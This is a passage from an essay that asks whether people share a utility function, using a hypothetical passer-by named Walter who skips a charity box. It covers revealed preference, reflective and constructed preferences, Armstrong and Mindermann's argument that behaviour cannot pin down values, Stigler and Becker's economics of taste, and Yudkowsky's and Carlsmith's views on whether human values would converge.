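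| Account of Walter | λ | Why he walks past | What might make him give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and consistent | 0.05 | The benefit is worth only 2.5 to him | An admiring audience |
| Caring and weak-willed | 0.4 | The benefit is worth 20 to him, but he is rushing for a train and puts it off | An automatic monthly payment |
| Caring and misinformed | 0.4 | He thinks only a tenth of the money reaches patients, so the benefit seems worth only 2 | Audited accounts |

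If Walter is selfish, he wants something different from the woman behind him, who gives every day, but if he is weak-willed or misinformed, the two may have the same utility function. Whether the evidence on altruism counts for or against shared values therefore depends on which preferences we treat as Walter's own.

### Judging by what he does

The simplest answer is that Walter prefers whatever he chooses. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. Choices are useful evidence because Walter has to give something up to make them, whereas he can praise the charity without giving up anything. Relying on choices also stops observers from replacing his judgement with their own, and Thoma (2020) counts this humility about other people's interests among the attractions of orthodox welfare economics. On this view, Walter's λ is below 0.1, and people plainly don't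 share a utility function.

But choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would not get what he wants from box A. The misinformed Walter is in the same position. An economist can allow for this by estimating his beliefs too, but that requires evidence beyond the choice itself.

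People's choices can also conflict with one another. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. If someone would pick an apple at one o'clock and a Mars bar at five, no single ranking of snacks fits both choices.

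A defender of revealed preference can treat "a Mars bar chosen at five" and "a Mars bar chosen at one" as different options. This removes the conflict, but if every occasion brings new options, Walter's utility function only records what he has done, and we can't use it to infer what he will want tomorrow.

### Judging by what he would want on reflection

Another approach is to look for the preferences that Walter would stand by after thinking about them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to keep $5, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An addict may crave a drug and wish that he didn't. If Walter wishes that other people's needs moved him more, he may not regard his desire to keep the money as truly his own.

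The economist John Harsanyi instead defined a person's "true" preferences as those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Infante and colleagues find a similar idea in the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who favour policies that steer people towards the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Under those conditions, the weak-willed Walter and the misinformed Walter would both give.

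A second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires, may be no more fundamental than the desire it concerns. For example, someone may wish to be generous only because generous people are popular. Thinking about morality also does not always make people less partial. Cappelen and colleagues found almost as much favouritism when they asked people what was morally right.

Infante and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that removing a person's mistakes may not leave a clear preference. They describe an experiment in which students who were given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell which figure is the mistake.

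Infante and colleagues also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take cream cake if it is displayed prominently on the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner might be too, because he can't work out how much to want cake from intelligence or memory. They conclude that economists who try to correct people's choices assume that a rational agent is trapped inside each person, with coherent preferences whose origin nobody has explained.

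This objection is more serious for the weak-willed Walter than for the misinformed one. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity. Walter's false belief about the charity is also a clear mistake, which the facts can correct. But if he favours giving when he is calm and keeping the money when he is in a hurry, calling the calm Walter the real one requires a further judgement.

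*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting people's preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. But Walter could achieve this either by giving to the charity or by no longer praising it, and coherence alone is no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

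Walter may have no settled preference to find. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire's view best fits the evidence on preferences.

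Much of that evidence concerns gambling. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets such as this one.

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | $3.00 (11 chances in 12) | $6.00 (1 chance in 12) | $2.25 gain |
| Riskier | $19.75 (2 chances in 12) | $1.25 (10 chances in 12) | $2.25 gain |

People chose the two bets about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet later set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Slovic argues that people who have to name a price pay more attention to the sums they could win, because a price is also a sum of money. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

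Someone with such preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a man prefers the safer bet but values it at $2 and the riskier one at $4. A dealer could sell him the riskier bet for $4, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for $2. The man would then be $2 poorer and have no bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this finding, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered preferences they had all along or formed new ones because inconsistency was expensive.

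Walter's case could be similar. Talking about the charity at dinner makes him think of the patients, and the box makes him think of his money. If he has no preference apart from these two reactions, he has no utility function to share.

This goes too far as a general view of altruism, because most of the Zurich students fell into the same type three months later. People may form each preference on the spot and still be guided by lasting concerns, which can differ from person to person.

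### Many values can explain the same behaviour

Even if Walter does have stable values, an observer could never work them out from his behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which is about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching what they do.

They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each possible action by how much the person wants it. The planner, which includes all of the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses, turns these scores into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and in this small example three very different combinations make Walter walk past the box.

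| Score for walking past | Score for giving | How Walter chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | He takes the action with the highest score |
| −1 | 0 | He takes the action with the lowest score |
| 0 | 0 | He walks past, whatever the scores are |

In the top row, Walter does what he wants. In the middle row, he wants to give but always does the opposite of what he wants. In the bottom row, he doesn't want anything. Watching him for longer wouldn't help us choose between the rows, because we could extend each one to cover whatever he did next. Asking him wouldn't help either, because his answers would be more behaviour that we could explain in just as many ways.

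Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they find that choosing the simplest doesn't solve the problem. Combinations like those in the table are among the simplest possible, because they need little more than a description of what Walter does. Any account of his values also has an opposite of about the same length, in which he has the reverse desires and acts against them. A realistic account would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer, though they give only an informal argument for this.

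This result means that behaviour alone can't refute the claim that everyone has the same utility function. For any utility function, some planner turns it into the behaviour of a kidney donor and another into that of a violent offender. Behaviour alone can't confirm the claim either, since two people who always act alike could want opposite things.

To infer people's preferences from their behavior, we have to assume something about how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The Zurich researchers, for example, assumed that students mostly chose what they preferred, with some random error. That is reasonable for simple choices between two payments, but less so for a man running for a train.

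Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. This similarity concerns how people interpret one another, not what they want. It is also limited, since in one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

### The same tastes at different prices

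Stigler and Becker explain how people with the same tastes can behave differently by using a theory in which people value what they produce with the goods they buy, their time and their skills, rather than the goods themselves. The cost of producing these things differs from person to person.

Their main example is the enjoyment of music. Suppose an experienced listener gets as much enjoyment from half an hour of Mozart as a beginner gets from two hours. If each could earn $20 an hour, that enjoyment costs the experienced listener $10 in forgone earnings and the beginner $40. The experienced listener will therefore enjoy more music even if their tastes are identical. Listening also builds skill, so the same enjoyment takes less time with practice, and an observer could easily mistake the resulting increase in enjoyment for a growing taste for music.

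Stigler and Becker also discuss social distinction, which people can gain by dressing fashionably, having a prestigious job or giving to approved charities. A person's distinction is the sum of what his social surroundings contribute and what his own efforts add. When his neighbours gain distinction, he loses some and has a reason to increase his efforts.

This could explain Walter's behaviour. Praising the charity at dinner earns him distinction at no cost, while a gift nobody sees earns him none. The explanation is testable because it predicts he would give if the box stood where his friends could see it.

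The trouble starts when the measurable differences run out. Suppose that the woman behind Walter has the same income and the same information, and that nobody is watching her either. An economist could still propose that she is more skilled at getting satisfaction from other people's welfare. Everyone would then have the same utility function,

U = Z − C

where Z is the satisfaction from helping and C is the cost. If s is a person's skill and B is the benefit to the recipient, Z = sB. But s now does exactly what λ did in the simple model. A skill of 0.4 and a λ of 0.4 lead to the same choice every time, so the economist has only renamed the difference between Walter and the woman. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, similarly calls Becker's theory a rearrangement of the conventional one, which economists can derive from it.

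Stigler and Becker acknowledge this risk. They call their hypothesis "trivial", since it only tells economists to apply standard economic reasoning as widely as possible, and they want readers to judge it by how much it explains. This is a sensible way to do research, because an economist who attributes behaviour to tastes too early may miss a difference in prices. But as a claim about human nature, the hypothesis has content only if researchers can measure the supposed skill separately from the giving. For instance, if practice makes giving more satisfying, people randomly assigned to practise giving should later give more than others.

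Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) based an experiment on Stigler and Becker's framework. They randomly changed the opportunities open to some participants, then examined their competitiveness, confidence and attitudes to risk. The results for risk and competitiveness over time were consistent with the framework, but people differed considerably at any given time. The study did not measure altruism.

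### Different beliefs, different emphasis

People may also disagree about what to do because they disagree about the facts. Scott Alexander (2018), in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, describes two people who both want to help poor countries. One supports foreign aid because she thinks it works, and the other opposes it because he thinks it props up corrupt governments. Alexander considers it possible that even the September 11 hijackers shared his values and differed only in their beliefs. But as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, almost any combination of values and errors could explain the same behavior, so that possibility tells us little about what the hijackers wanted.

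Alexander's argument about emphasis is more persuasive. Two men might each care much more about their wives than about strangers, and each give a little money to the poor in Africa. One treats his devotion to his wife as an exception and concludes that we should help everyone equally. The other treats his donation as an exception and concludes that we should put those closest to us first. They may have the same λ for their wives and the same λ for strangers, in which case their stated principles exaggerate how much they differ. Principles can also hide a difference, as they may between Walter and the woman behind him, who both believe that everyone should support the charity.

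Alexander expects nearly everyone to have some instinct to favour their own group and some instinct to help outsiders, in amounts that vary continuously, which is close to the same-ingredients reading. He accepts that a gradual difference is still a difference, and he does not conclude that everyone has the same values. He also describes a dispute that no fact seemed able to settle. He and a former girlfriend agreed on almost every political and social question, but after about a dozen debates they were no closer to agreeing on whether it is good to create extra happy people.

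Some writers on internet forums argue that humans must share a utility function because arguments can change people's minds. Yudkowsky offers a more careful version of this idea in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. When Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it is not, each believes most people would agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments. Without this common standard, Bob and Sally would have different aims and nothing to argue about. Yudkowsky suggests that even a psychopath shares the standard if, once fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about other people.

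Yudkowsky acknowledges that Bob and Sally could be wrong to think they have a common standard, and some psychopaths might refuse the pill. One reader replied that his highest goal was to make himself happy, which made it hard for him to discuss morality with people who believed in altruism.

Even successful persuasion doesn't show that people have the same values. Suppose a donation costs 5 and people believe it brings a benefit of 10. Only those with a λ above 0.5 will give. If people learn that the benefit is really 50, the threshold falls to 0.1. A person with a λ of 0.15 and a person with a λ of 0.45 will then both change their minds and give, although the second cares three times as much as the first. Everyone who changes their mind must care at least a little, which supports the same-ingredients reading but not the same-form reading.

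### Would people agree if they knew more?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is Yudkowsky's proposal for how an extremely powerful AI could serve humanity without imposing its programmers' morality. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where these wishes agreed.

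In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded, the AI should not count the killing as something he wants. By the same reasoning, it would conclude that the misinformed Walter wants to give.

The proposal does not require everyone to rank all outcomes the same way. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. But the proposal relies on the assumption that reflection would bring people closer together on important questions, and Yudkowsky admits that this might be wrong. He worries that only a fifth of people might care about kindness, and that the rest could outvote them.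 If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such convergence "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He argues that people whose values seem almost identical in ordinary life might want very different worlds if they had unlimited power. He quotes Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that follow the same route through a city before heading for opposite ends of the region.

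Suppose Ida values all happiness, while Sam values happiness only if it comes from real experiences. As long as nobody can build a machine that simulates a happy life, they agree about every available option. Now suppose someone invents one, and each of them could decide how to use 100 units of resources. Each unit produces 1 unit of happiness in ordinary life or 10 in a machine. Ida would put all 100 units into machines, creating a world worth 1,000 to her and nothing to Sam. Sam would put all 100 units into ordinary life, creating a world worth 100 to both of them.

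Other small differences would matter much less. Suppose instead that Ida gives happiness a weight of 1.01 and knowledge a weight of 1, while Sam does the reverse, and that each unit of resources produces one unit of either. Ida would create only happiness and Sam only knowledge, but each would value the other's world about 1% less than their own. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument needs a better account of when small differences become large ones. He also thinks many people with such power would create a far better world than an AI with completely alien goals.

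The same-form reading does not avoid this problem. If Bob wants everything for Bob and Sally wants everything for Sally, they follow the same rule, but giving either of them unlimited power would be terrible for the other. Carlsmith points out that people have never relied on a common utility function to live together. They rely partly on checks and balances, which stop any one person from pursuing their values to the limit.

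To show that people would converge, researchers would have to specify in advance what counts as reflection. They would then have to show that people with opposing interests move closer together when they reflect separately, regardless of the order in which they hear the arguments. Showing that arguments change people's minds would not be enough. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some participants contradicted their earlier view of what was rational after hearing an argument about how to choose between gambles, but they might have changed their minds again after hearing the opposite argument.

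Showing that people would diverge requires finding differences that remain after they have had the same facts and plenty of time to think, and showing that these differences would make one person's ideal world much worse for another. The Zurich experiments found lasting differences between well-informed people but did not test whether careful reflection would reduce them.

Walter's case is easier to test. We could show him the charity's accounts, offer him an automatic payment that nobody else would know about, and give him a month to think it over. If he still kept his $5, the selfish explanation would become much more likely, assuming he doesn't always do the opposite of what he wants.
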